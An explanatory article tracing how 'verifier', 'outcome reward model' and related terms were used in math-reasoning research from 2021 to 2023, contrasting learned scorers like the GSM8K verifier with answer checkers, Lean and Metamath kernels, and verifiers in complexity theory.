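# Verifiers, outcome reward models and process reward models: how math reasoning research named its scorers, 2021 to 2023

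## Scoring candidate solutions to a math problem

A language model answers a math word problem by writing out a solution step by step, and an early mistake usually spoils the rest. One remedy is to have the model write many solutions and then pick the best, which requires a way to tell good solutions from bad ones. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory in London, trained a second model to do the picking. An OpenAI team called this model a "verifier" in 2021, while a DeepMind team in 2022 and OpenAI researchers in 2023 wrote of "outcome-supervised" and "process-supervised" reward models. Logicians and computer scientists already used "verifier" for a procedure that checks a proof or certificate against fixed rules and whose verdict, unlike a trained model's, carries a guarantee.

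### Three solutions to one problem

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps of ordinary arithmetic. In one sample problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and sixteen people share them equally. The task is to find how many cookies each person eats. The reference solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, converts 8 dozen to 96 cookies, and divides by 16 to get 6.

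Suppose a language model returns three solutions:

- The correct solution: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96 cookies; 96 ÷ 16 = 6. Answer: 6.
- The wrong solution: 4 × 12 = 48 cookies; 48 ÷ 16 = 3. Answer: 3.
- The lucky solution: 4 batches and 2 dozen make 4 + 2 = 6. Answer: 6.

The wrong solution treats each batch as one dozen. The lucky solution adds the number of batches to the number of dozens and leaves out the sixteen people, but its one sum and its final answer are both correct.

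Models sometimes reach a correct final answer through a wrong step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) includes an example about a man who changes his face mask twice each time he goes out and goes out three times a day. Asked how many masks he uses in two days, the model correctly answered 12, but its solution said that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". For each of ten models, the team had annotators read 200 solutions with correct final answers. The share with at least one wrong step ranged from 3.4% to 19.8%, depending on how the team had trained the model and chosen among its samples, though the researchers warn that these figures are noisy.

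Harder problems give a solver more ways to reach the right answer by luck. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Mang, Chen and colleagues categorized the unsound ways a small model reached right answers. One category is numerical coincidence, which they illustrate with a solver who cancels the sixes in 16/64 and correctly gets 1/4. Beth's 4 + 2 belongs there too. In other cases the model assumed what it needed. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a solution that assumes three values of an unknown function without giving a reason and gets the expected result. Stronger models also do this. Mang and colleagues found unsound reasoning behind the right answer in 4 of 29 GPT-5 solutions, though they had selected the questions because a weaker model had solved them only by bad reasoning.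 The rate on ordinary problems is presumably lower.

### The answer check

An answer check is a program that compares a solution's final answer with a stored reference answer. It ignores the working and can't score a solution without the reference answer. Uesato and colleagues could use exact string matching because every GSM8K answer is an integer. On the cookie problem, where the stored answer is 6, their program would pass the correct solution and the lucky one, and fail the wrong one.

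The typical error of a program that checks final answers is to reject a correct answer written in a different form. For example, "half a dozen" fails a string match against "6". In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with three popular answer checkers, which they call "rule-based verifiers", since the word "verifier" has come to cover these programs too. When the checkers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time, but they recognised only 86% of correct answers on average, missing such pairs as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". *TinyV* (2025) traces most of these misses to ordinary words in either the model's answer or the reference answer. In a test on 500 competition problems, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that the checker rejected 52 correct answers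 and accepted no wrong ones. One of the 52 was 0.028672, which equals the reference answer, 448/15625.

A language model can make the comparison instead, since it can connect hours with minutes, but the results are mixed. Huang and colleagues used this method to raise the share of recognised answers from 84% to 92% on one dataset, then found that empty characters or garbled text could cause many of the models to approve a wrong answer. In the 500-problem test, a language model wrongly accepted 168 answers and wrongly refused 81, making more errors of both kinds than the rules did.

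### The learned scorer

Outside a benchmark, a system that has to show a user one of the three cookie solutions has no answer key to check them against. If it had the answer, 6, it would not need the solutions. It can instead use a learned scorer, a trained model that takes a problem and a candidate solution and returns a number. For Cobbe and colleagues, the number is an estimated probability that the solution is correct. They call the language model that writes the candidates the generator.

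Researchers first use the answer check to train the scorer. They have the generator write many solutions to problems with known answers, run the check on each solution, and use the results as training labels. The papers of 2022 and 2023 also used human judgments of single steps. At test time, the scorer's only inputs are the problem and the text of the candidate solution. After the system picks a solution, researchers use the check again to grade it.

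During training, a solution that reaches the right answer by luck receives the same "correct" label as a sound one, so some of the scorer's training examples reward bad reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues note this problem in a sentence and accept it. That was reasonable for their purpose, because labeling solutions this way takes almost no work once the answers exist, while the alternative would have required people to read every solution patiently.

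The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N selection, which samples N solutions, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. If the scorer gives the correct cookie solution 0.9, the lucky one 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, best-of-3 returns the correct solution. If the lucky solution had scored highest, the answer check would still have recorded a success. If a generator solves a given problem one time in five, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Picking at random from the ten succeeds 20% of the time and using a perfect scorer succeeds 89% of the time, so where the system falls in that range depends on the quality of the scorer.

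Cobbe and colleagues drew 100 candidates per problem. Uesato and colleagues drew 96 and usually added up the scores of all candidates with the same final answer before choosing, so several middling solutions ending in 6 could outweigh one high-scoring solution ending in 3. With OpenAI's smaller model, accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". A larger set of candidates is more likely to include a wrong solution with an unusually high score.

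Many researchers would have called such a scorer a reward model, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots on tasks such as a backflip, for which nobody could write down a suitable reward. They asked people which of two short clips looked better and fitted a reward function to the answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did the same for text. They trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries, then used its score both as the reward in training and for best-of-N selection. A scorer of math solutions can serve the same two purposes, but its labels come from an answer key or from judgments of correctness rather than from people's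 preferences.

A related term is value function. It refers to an estimate, made partway through a solution, of the chance that the solution will reach the correct answer. Suppose the generator has written only that Beth bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies. If 80 out of 100 continuations would reach the correct answer, 6, the value at that point is 0.8. If the generator had instead started with 4 × 12 = 48 cookies, the value would be close to zero. Stiennon and colleagues used a reward model that scored only finished summaries and a separate network that estimated value along the way. Cobbe and colleagues combined the two roles in one scorer, which by default produces a number after every token (a word or fragment of a word). They describe it as a token-level value function.

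### The formal verifier

A formal verifier takes a statement in a formal language together with a proof, and accepts only if every step of the proof follows the rules of a formal system. In Lean, a proof assistant (software for writing proofs that a machine can check), the program that does this is the kernel. The kernel can't check English, so to use Lean on Beth's cookies, somebody must first turn the claim into a formula, such as 4 × 2 × 12 = 16 × 6. Lean can prove an equation this small by calculating. The Lean Language Reference, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, shows a one-word command that proves 1 + 1 = 2 and fails on the false claim 1 ≠ 1. With the wrong solution's answer, the formula becomes 4 × 2 × 12 = 16 × 3, or 96 = 48, which has no proof. The number being checked comes from the candidate solution, and the check doesn't use the reference answer.

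Lean can accept the equations in a flawed solution because the equations themselves are true. Translated literally, the lucky solution's only step is 4 + 2 = 6, and the wrong solution's steps are 4 × 12 = 48 and 48 ÷ 16 = 3. The mistakes lie in how the equations relate to the cookies, which a kernel that receives only the equations cannot check. The Lean Language Reference accordingly separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Even checking the proof's validity requires some trust, for instance that Lean's logic is sound and that no bug affects all the checking programs in use at once. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, adds that the operating system and the hardware must be trusted too.

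In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate the individual steps of a solution into Lean statements, then ran automated provers on them. They tested the method on GSM8K and two harder collections. Each step ended in one of four states: it needed no checking, the translation failed, the prover found a proof, or the prover found none. A step in the last group may still be correct, since the translation may have garbled the claim or the prover may have run out of attempts. Some subjects, including geometry and combinatorics, are also awkward to express in Lean.

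### Two kinds of error

Logicians call a checker sound if it never accepts anything incorrect, and complete if it accepts everything correct. Both properties depend on what "correct" means. If only the final answer counts, the answer check is nearly sound but well short of complete, as the 99% and 86% above suggest. If the reasoning counts too, the check is unsound because it accepts solutions that reach the right answer by luck. Given the trust just described, Lean's kernel is sound for formal statements, but the surrounding process of translating and proving is incomplete.

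A learned scorer is neither sound nor complete on either reading. It returns a number, so someone must choose a threshold for accepting a solution, and raising that threshold reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong refusals. When Uesato and colleagues had one of their models decline the 30% of questions on which its chosen solution scored lowest, the error rate on the questions it answered fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Declining half of the questions cut it to 1.5%. That is a very useful improvement for a tutoring program, but the rate was measured on one set of problems and could change on another.

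The phrase "false positive" has two uses in this literature. It can mean a wrong solution that a scorer or checker accepts, or a solution with wrong reasoning that the answer check labels correct because its final answer is right. Cobbe and colleagues use the second meaning for their training labels, and Mang and colleagues use it throughout. The two uses can conflict. The OpenAI team published an example of a solution with a right answer and a faulty explanation, which the scorer gave a low score. They list it as a false negative because the final answer is correct, but add that the low score was right because the explanation was wrong. Another of their examples is a false positive in the first sense. The solution subtracts 400 from the price of the wrong piece of jewellery, but the scorer rates it correct.

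Cobbe and colleagues knew that their scorer overrated some wrong solutions and underrated some correct ones, and that a large enough search could find solutions that exploited its errors. They still called it a verifier, a term logicians and computer scientists would expect for a proof checker like Lean's kernel. A year later, Uesato and colleagues treated the two terms as synonyms, writing of reward models "also known as verifiers".

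## What "verifier" meant before 2021

Computer scientists in several fields used the word "verifier" before 2021, but the fields differed in how reliable they expected a verifier to be. In complexity theory and formal logic, the definition of a verifier limits the errors it can make. Machine learning researchers also used the word, and the related "verification", for trained classifiers whose error rates they could determine only by testing.

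### Checking a certificate

Complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. One of its central distinctions is between finding a solution and checking one somebody else has found. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, illustrate the difference with a crossword, which takes far more effort to fill in than to check.

One of their examples is the subset sum problem, which asks whether some selection from a list of numbers adds up to a given target. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 31, 45, 52, 68 and the target is 128. A solver might have to try many of the 64 possible selections. But if someone proposes 31, 45 and 52, a short program can confirm that all three are on the list and add up to 128. The proposed selection is called a certificate, and the program that checks it is a verifier. If the proposal is 14, 45 and 68, the sum is 127 and the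 verifier rejects it. The answer could still be yes, since a different certificate may pass. If the target is 10, no certificate can pass, because every number on the list is too large.

Fifty numbers allow 2⁵⁰ selections, more than a thousand trillion, but checking one takes at most fifty look-ups and additions. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a yes answer can be checked quickly in this way. In Arora and Barak's definition, a problem is in NP if there is a program M, the verifier, such that the answer for an input x is yes exactly when M(x, u) = 1 for some certificate u. The length of the certificate and the running time of M must stay below some fixed power of the length of x, such as its square or cube.

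The words "exactly when" guarantee that at least one certificate passes if the answer is yes, and that every certificate fails if the answer is no. A program that accepts even one certificate for a "no" input is not a verifier for that problem. The University of Illinois' *Algorithms & Models of Computation* (2020) course lists these as two separate conditions and offers "certifier" as another name for the program. Boston University's *Theory of Computation* (2026) course still defines a verifier as a deterministic algorithm, one that always gives the same verdict on the same input.

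The original definition of NP used an imaginary machine instead of a verifier. Arora and Barak explain that the name stands for "non-deterministic polynomial-time" and refers to this machine, which can take either of two options at each step. The machine answers yes if any sequence of choices leads it to accept. This definition is equivalent to the one with a verifier because a successful sequence of choices can serve as the certificate, and an ordinary program can follow the sequence to check it.

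### Errors with a known bound

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) proposed a looser kind of proof, in which a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a verifier that has to work quickly. Both can make random choices. The verifier may accept a false statement, but only with very small probability.

One of their examples uses squares in modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Modulo 7, the squares of 1 to 6 leave the remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1, so 1, 2 and 4 are squares and 3, 5 and 6 are not. Suppose a prover claims that 3 is not a square. The verifier secretly tosses a coin, picks a random number, say 2, and squares it to get 4. If the coin lands heads, the verifier sends 4. If it lands tails, the verifier multiplies 4 by 3 to get 12 and sends the remainder, 5.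 The prover must say how the coin landed. Heads always produces a square and tails never does, so a prover that can recognise squares will always be right.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that 2 is not a square modulo 7. Heads and tails both produce 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, so the prover can only guess how the coin landed, and each round exposes the false claim half the time. The prover's chance of avoiding exposure is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and about 1 in a million after twenty. For a modulus as small as 7, the verifier could simply list the squares. The protocol is useful for very large composite moduli, where nobody knew an efficient way to recognise squares without help.

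The general definition requires the verifier, for sufficiently long inputs, to accept true statements with a probability very close to 1 and false ones with a probability very close to 0. Goldwasser and colleagues define "very close" to mean that, for an input of length n, the probability of error eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and every higher power of 1/n. Repeating the protocol and taking a majority vote can reduce it to below 1/2ⁿ. The limit on false acceptances applies to every possible prover, including one designed to cheat, and the verifier needs to trust only its own coin tosses.

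Repetition helps here because each run uses new random coin flips. But a trained scorer that overrates a wrong solution will normally give it the same score if run again.

### Checking each inference

Metamath, an older and simpler proof assistant than Lean, is an especially clear example of a kernel checking a proof one inference at a time. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) describe it as resting on a single rule, substitution, and note that a checker for it needs only several hundred lines of code.

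They illustrate the rule with a proof that 3 + 2 = 5. The proof works backwards from this goal, using the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. Substituting 3 + 2 for A and 5 for C makes the theorem's conclusion match the goal. This leaves B to be chosen, and 4 + 1 is a good choice. The theorem's two conditions then become new goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second is Metamath's definition of 5, so only the first still needs a proof. The kernel checks that the substitutions fit and that no goal remains open at the end, but not whether 4 + 1 was a sensible choice.

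A poor choice can therefore be a legal step. If B is 4 + 2, the theorem still applies, but it produces the goals 3 + 2 = 4 + 2 and 4 + 2 = 5. Both are false, so no further steps can complete the proof.

Program verification applies the same idea to software. To verify a sorting routine with a proof assistant, for example, an engineer states as a theorem that the routine always returns its input in order, then writes a proof that the kernel checks. The guarantee covers every possible input, which testing can't do, but it depends on the theorem correctly describing what the routine should do.

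### Verification as classification

In machine learning, "verification" often meant using a trained model to decide whether a claim was true. In an early example, *Signature Verification Using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network*, Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1993) trained a network to compare signatures written on a pen-input tablet. The network turns a signature into a list of numbers, and the system measures how far this list is from one stored for the genuine signer. The system accepts the signature if the distance is below a chosen threshold and otherwise rejects it as a forgery. Speaker verification is the same task for voices, where the system decides whether a recording comes from the person the speaker claims to be.

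Later researchers applied the word to written claims. In *FEVER* (2018), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues built a dataset of 185,445 claims for what they called "verification, also referred to as fact checking". Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, for instance by negating them or replacing a name. In a separate stage, annotators labelled whether Wikipedia supported each claim, refuted it, or had too little information to decide. To confirm the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States, for example, a system has to combine a sentence placing the riots in Los Angeles County with another giving that county's rank.

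The labels are judgments about evidence. Under the guidelines, annotators decided whether the selected sentences gave them "strong reason to believe" a claim. They were advised not to mark "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted by a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, since she could hold two citizenships. Five annotators labelled each claim in a sample of about 7,500. Their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers rechecked 227 examples and found 91.2% correctly annotated. Most of the faulty ones had the right label but insufficient evidence.

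Thorne and colleagues then tested a simple automatic system, which retrieved Wikipedia pages, selected sentences and classified the claim. It chose the right label 50.91% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. When they also required the correct evidence for supported and refuted claims, accuracy fell to 31.87%. The team presented these weak results as a starting point for others. The term "verification" did not depend on how well a system performed. By 2020, researchers commonly called the final classifying stage "claim verification", as *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) shows.

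The use closest to OpenAI's in 2021 comes from reading comprehension, in which a system answers questions about a passage. *Read + Verify* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2018) used SQuAD 2.0, which includes 53,775 questions that can't be answered from their passages. For example, a question may be about the decline of rainforests when the passage describes their spread. Systems of the time tended to pick out a plausible phrase anyway. *Read + Verify* added a second trained model, the "answer verifier", to check the first model's answer.

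The first model, the reader, extracts a candidate answer and estimates the probability that the question has none. The answer verifier takes the candidate, the sentence containing it and the question, and makes its own estimate of that probability. The system averages the two estimates and declines to answer if the average exceeds a threshold tuned on development data. The team tried three verifier designs, one of which adapted the first GPT model, which OpenAI had pretrained on a large body of text. On its own, the GPT-based verifier correctly told answerable from unanswerable questions 74.5% of the time, while the best design, which combined GPT with another network, reached 76.2%.

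Adding that verifier to the strongest reader raised accuracy on the same task from 77.0% to 78.6%. Although the verifier was meant to catch unsupported answers, the improvement came mostly from answering more of the answerable questions. Wrong refusals fell from 13.2% to 10.9% of all examples, while wrong attempts at unanswerable questions rose from 9.9% to 10.3%. Hu and colleagues reported these errors and still called the component a verifier.

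They also described older work on "answer validation", in which researchers in 2002 ranked several candidate answers to find the most reliable one. This resembles best-of-N selection, although the candidates were not step-by-step solutions. In reading comprehension, "verifier" soon became an ordinary name for a part of the system. Zhang, Yang and Zhao (2020), in *Retrospective Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension*, refer to "an essential verification module called verifier" and aim to design a better one.

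### The formal verifier and the value function in GPT-f

At OpenAI, Polu and Sutskever used "verifier" in the logicians' sense. In September 2020 they presented GPT-f, an automated prover that combines a language model with a Metamath kernel. They trained the model on Metamath's main library, which holds about 38,000 proofs, broken into roughly three million steps. Given a goal, the model writes a possible next step.

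The kernel appears in a section headed "Formal Verifier". Polu and Sutskever wrote their own in Python because exchanging messages with an existing kernel would have been slow and brittle. Theirs checks that the model's formulas are grammatical and applies the substitution rule. It can export a finished proof in Metamath's standard format for an independent kernel to recheck.

A proof search starts from the theorem and works backwards. The language model generates 32 candidate steps for the first goal, and the kernel rejects those that break the rules. Each surviving step creates new goals, or none if it proves its goal outright. The program then picks an open goal and has the model generate another 32 steps. It does this for up to 128 goals in one attempt, and succeeds if some chain of steps leaves no open goals. In the standard test, each theorem got four attempts.

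Because so many steps are legal, the order in which the program takes up goals matters a great deal. Polu and Sutskever first ranked each goal by the probability the language model had assigned to the steps leading to it. Every extra step lowers that probability, so the search tended to explore many shallow goals before pursuing any one line in depth. They then replaced this ranking with a learned scorer, which they called a "value function".

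The researchers trained it with what they call an "outcome objective". Each training example consists of a goal from an earlier search, the word "OUTCOME" and a letter, P if the search had proved the goal and N if it had not. The language model learned to predict the letter, so the researchers didn't need a separate scoring network. The probability the model assigns to P is its estimate of how likely the goal is to be provable.

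When a step creates two goals, the value function gives each goal the product of their two estimates, because the step is useful only if both goals are provable. If the model gives 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 a probability of 0.8 and 4 + 1 = 5 a probability of 0.9, each goal has a value of 0.72. If choosing 4 + 2 instead creates two false goals with probabilities of 0.1 each, their value is 0.01, and the program will put them off until it has tried more promising ones.

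The kernel made it possible to produce these labels without human annotators. P is more reliable than N. A goal gets a P if the search finds a proof that the kernel accepts and an N if it finds none within its limits, so a provable but difficult goal can get an N. This flaw is tolerable when choosing where to search next, because a goal that the current prover can't reach is a poor use of search time even if a proof exists.

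Polu and Sutskever repeated the process. They searched for proofs of the training theorems, added any new proofs and labels to the training data, retrained the model, and searched again, using the new value function to choose goals. For comparison, they ran the same cycle with the new proofs but no value function. The percentages below show how many of about 1,000 validation theorems each version proved.

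| Model size | Before the cycle | After two rounds, new proofs only | After two rounds, with value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 34.79% | 38.34% | 40.70% |
| 700 million parameters | 42.56% | 43.15% | 47.21% |

For the larger model, nearly all of the gain came with the value function, while the smaller model benefited more from the extra proofs. With longer searches and 32 attempts per theorem, the larger model proved 56.22% of the theorems in a separate test set, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system. Much of that difference has other causes, including the additional attempts and the model's prior training on mathematical text and code.

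The value function could be wrong. When a model fitted its training data too closely, the repeated cycle worked much less well, and Polu and Sutskever suspected that the model had become overconfident in its predictions. A wrong estimate could waste search time or cause the program to miss a proof, but it couldn't make an invalid proof pass, because the kernel had to accept every step. Metamath's maintainers accepted 23 of GPT-f's proofs into their library as shorter replacements for existing ones, and they could check each proof without knowing anything about the network that had found it.

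By the end of 2020, there were two traditions of using the word "verifier", one in logic and complexity theory, where verifiers came with guarantees, and one in machine learning, where they did not. The learned half of GPT-f would have counted as a verifier in the machine learning tradition, but Polu and Sutskever used the word only for the kernel.

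## The verifier in the GSM8K paper of 2021

In October 2021, about a year after GPT-f, Cobbe and colleagues, another team at OpenAI, built a model they called a "verifier". It is a language model from the GPT-3 family with two extra parameters, and it applies no fixed rules.

### The dataset and the baseline

The team wanted problems that language models found hard but a bright middle-school student could solve. Freelancers wrote the first thousand, each with a worked solution, and workers from the data-labelling company Surge AI helped write the rest. Writers could start from suggestions from GPT-3. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team fixed or discarded any problem on which the answers differed. In a second round on a smaller sample, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems, which the team used as its estimate of the share with serious errors or ambiguities.

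That estimate now looks low. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of faulty GSM8K questions at about 5%. One question starts with ten stalls of cows and later refers to "the twenty stalls". Vendrow and colleagues examined test questions, but the training problems came from the same process. A wrong reference answer in the training set would give the verifier wrong labels to learn from.

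The team hoped to beat ordinary fine-tuning, in which they continued GPT-3's training on the human solutions to about 7,500 problems and then had it write a single solution to each test problem. When the model wrote an expression such as 4*2= inside special brackets, a calculator program filled in the 8. This prevented many arithmetic slips, but it did not stop the model from choosing the wrong calculation. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) solved 20.6% of the test problems. When the team trained it to give the answer without any working, it solved 5.2%.

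Accuracy rose slowly with model size. The team extended the trend and estimated that a fine-tuned model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, more than 50,000 times the 175 billion in the largest GPT-3. They described the extrapolation as naive, but it gave them a reason to look for a method that improved faster.

### Training the verifier

The method has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model on the human solutions for two epochs, meaning two passes through the training set. This model is the generator.
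2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, or about 750,000 in total.
3. Run the answer check on each solution and label it 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. Train a second model, the verifier, on these labelled solutions for one epoch.
5. For each test problem, have the generator write 100 new solutions, score them with the verifier and return the one with the highest score.

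The generator trained for only two epochs, compared with 20 for the baseline model. With longer training, its accuracy on a single attempt kept rising, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts was correct soon fell, because the model became overconfident and its solutions to a given problem became too similar. Best-of-N selection needs varied solutions because the verifier can pick a correct one only if the generator produces it.

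The verifier starts as a copy of the generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the original GPT-3. Cobbe and colleagues then kept the two networks separate so that the generator would not overfit. They thought a single network could in principle do both jobs, and a concurrent paper trained one model to generate and rank solutions.

To turn a language model into a scorer, the team made use of something it already computes. At each position in a text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and a higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next. The team reserved one special token for the verifier's predictions and calculated the score from its logit:

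score = gain × logit + bias

The verifier has two extra parameters, a gain and a bias. The rest of what it uses to judge a solution is the network it inherited from the generator, modified by further training.

Training reduces a penalty, the squared difference between the verifier's score and the label. The wrong cookie solution has a label of 0, so a score of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.04 and a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.81. The team also tried cross-entropy, a more common penalty for yes-or-no predictions, and found that it made a negligible difference.

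During training, the verifier's second task is to keep predicting the next token of the human-written solutions. Cobbe and colleagues added the losses for the two tasks without weighting either. Since there were 100 generated solutions for every human one, they repeated the human solutions 100 times to keep the mix equal. Verifiers trained on both tasks did better than verifiers trained on the labels alone. They reasoned that a model that better understands how solutions are written should be better at telling them apart.

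### A score after every token

The team compared two versions of the verifier. A solution-level verifier gives one score, after the last token. A token-level verifier, the default, gives a score after every token. In training, each token receives the label of the whole solution, and nobody judges the individual steps. So a harmless opening such as "Beth bakes" gets the label 0 in the wrong cookie solution, and the meaningless sum 4 + 2 gets the label 1 in the lucky solution.

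These labels are crude for any one solution but informative on average. Suppose again that 80% of the cookie solutions that begin with 4 × 2 = 8 dozen go on to reach the answer 6. After that opening, the verifier meets the label 1 in 80% of cases and the label 0 in 20%. If it always gives the opening the score v, its average penalty is

0.8(1 − v)² + 0.2v²

The average squared penalty is smallest when v = 0.8, the proportion of solutions that succeeded. It therefore pushes the score towards the chance of eventual success, which is why Cobbe and colleagues could call the token-level version a value function. That chance depends on the generator, and a stronger one might complete the same opening correctly 95% of the time.

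Predicting success at every token is harder and noisier than judging a finished solution, and the token-level verifier improved more slowly at first. It ended up ahead and was still improving late in training, while the solution-level verifier soon began to overfit, probably because it could memorise answers. Every correct solution to the cookie problem ends in 6, so a verifier can fit the training labels by memorising that number and ignoring the working, which does not help on a new problem. A token-level verifier must also make predictions before the final answer appears, when it cannot rely on that number. Cobbe and colleagues hypothesized that this encouraged it to judge the reasoning.

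Another of their experiments suggests that scoring every token may have helped mostly by limiting overfitting. They trained both versions with 20% dropout, which discourages memorising by randomly switching off that share of a network's internal signals. The solution-level verifier improved a great deal and reached about the same accuracy as the token-level one. Two years later, in *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) used the same basic method with much smaller models that wrote their solutions in Python. They found that applying the label to every token still gave consistently better results than applying it once to the whole solution.

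Token-level scores also let the team see where a verifier changed its estimate. They coloured the text of five hand-picked solutions according to the score at each token. In one correct solution, the score starts out uncertain and rises as the solution progresses, probably because so many of the training samples were wrong. In another solution, the score declines along the way. That solution then gives a total of $64 instead of adding 64, 16 and 8 to get $88, and the verifier confidently rates it incorrect.

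### Results

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. The team described the gain as roughly equal to a 30-fold increase in model size, since 175 divided by 6 is about 29. This comparison leaves out computation, because the small generator produces 100 solutions and the large model only one. If computation per token is proportional to model size, the 100 solutions take more than three times as much computation as the single one, not counting the verifier.

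In one published example, the problem is to find how much food a kennel needs in a week for three German Shepherds, which each eat 5 kilograms a day, and two bulldogs, which each eat 3. The fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model multiplied 5 by 7 for the Shepherds and 2 by 7 for the bulldogs, and answered 49. With verification, the system of the same size returned a solution that adds 15 kilograms a day for the Shepherds to 6 for the bulldogs, then multiplies the total of 21 by 7 to get the correct answer, 147.

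In its announcement, OpenAI reported that its system had nearly twice the accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3 model. It also gave some of the problems to a small group of children aged 9 to 12, who scored 60%, while the system scored 55% on the same problems. According to Vendrow and colleagues, by early 2025 frontier models were reaching about 95% on GSM8K and some developers had stopped reporting scores on it. Researchers still use it for experimental designs, as in *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026).

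On small training sets, verification was no better than fine-tuning. The team again attributed this to memorisation, since a verifier trained on few problems learns their final answers before it learns anything about sound reasoning that carries over to new problems. Verification overtook fine-tuning as the training set grew, and larger models needed fewer problems to reach that point.

### The limits the team described

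The GSM8K system writes 100 solutions and returns the one with the highest score, even if all 100 are wrong. It has no signal that a solution is correct, so it doesn't stop when it writes one. OpenAI's announcement describes it as trained to recognise its mistakes "so that it can try repeatedly until it finds a solution that works". That would better fit GPT-f, which could stop when the kernel accepted a proof. In another published example, Cindy's schoolbooks weigh 17 pounds altogether, but with verification the smaller system returned a solution that left out the maths and science books and answered 13, and the larger one answered 15.

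The paper is worded more carefully than the announcement, and in it Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions labelled correct contain flawed reasoning. More samples of the same kind would not remove this problem, because if a mistake usually leads to the right answer, a verifier that fits its labels well will score it highly. The verifier can learn to penalise bad reasoning only to the extent that such reasoning tends to produce wrong answers. On grade-school arithmetic it often does, which may be why the verifier could give a low score to the published solution with a correct answer and a faulty explanation.

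The verifier also made some simpler errors. It gave a low score to one sound solution, possibly because the problem mentions both "4 times" and "4 potatoes". In another example, it approved a subtraction from the price of the wrong jewel, and the team comments that verifiers sometimes fail to match quantities to the right objects. Much of solving a GSM8K problem is keeping track of quantities.

Such errors matter more as the number of candidates grows, which would explain why accuracy fell beyond about 400. An example with invented numbers shows how accuracy can rise and then fall. Suppose that on a hard problem one solution in 100 is correct, and one in 10,000 is wrong but scores higher than any correct one. The system succeeds if its sample includes at least one correct solution and none of these misleading ones. With 100 candidates, it succeeds about 63% of the time, and most failures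 occur because no candidate is correct. With 400, it succeeds 94% of the time. With 3,200, the sample almost certainly includes a correct solution, but 27% of the time it also includes a misleading one, so the success rate drops to 73%.

Voting offers some protection against the verifier's mistakes, since its top-ranked solution isn't always correct. Instead of returning that solution, the system can take the highest-scoring few and choose their most common final answer. Results were best when the top three to five of 100 candidates voted, or about the top 30 of 3,200.

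Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, as expected, since a large generator produces more correct solutions and so makes the choice easier. But verification remained very effective even when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. They concluded that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" to separate one generator's good solutions from its bad ones.

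Liu and colleagues later tested every combination of three generators and three verifiers, with the verifier choosing from 48 candidates each time, and their results complicate this argument. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved, and its first row shows the generators' results on a single attempt.

| Verifier size | 125M generator | 350M generator | 1.3B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
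| No verifier | 63.1 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| 125 million | 68.9 | 68.8 | 71.7 |
| 350 million | 67.3 | 71.3 | 78.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 76.1 | 79.2 | 81.5 |

In the study by Liu and colleagues, the size of the verifier mattered more than the size of the generator. The smallest generator with the largest verifier solved 76.1% of the problems, and the reverse pairing solved 71.7%. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results differ. Liu and colleagues used models far smaller than GPT-3, had them write code, and first trained the generators on 12.3 million synthetic problems. That training may have left less for a larger generator to add. Still, the success of small verifiers in 2021 now looks like weaker evidence about how verifiers work in general.

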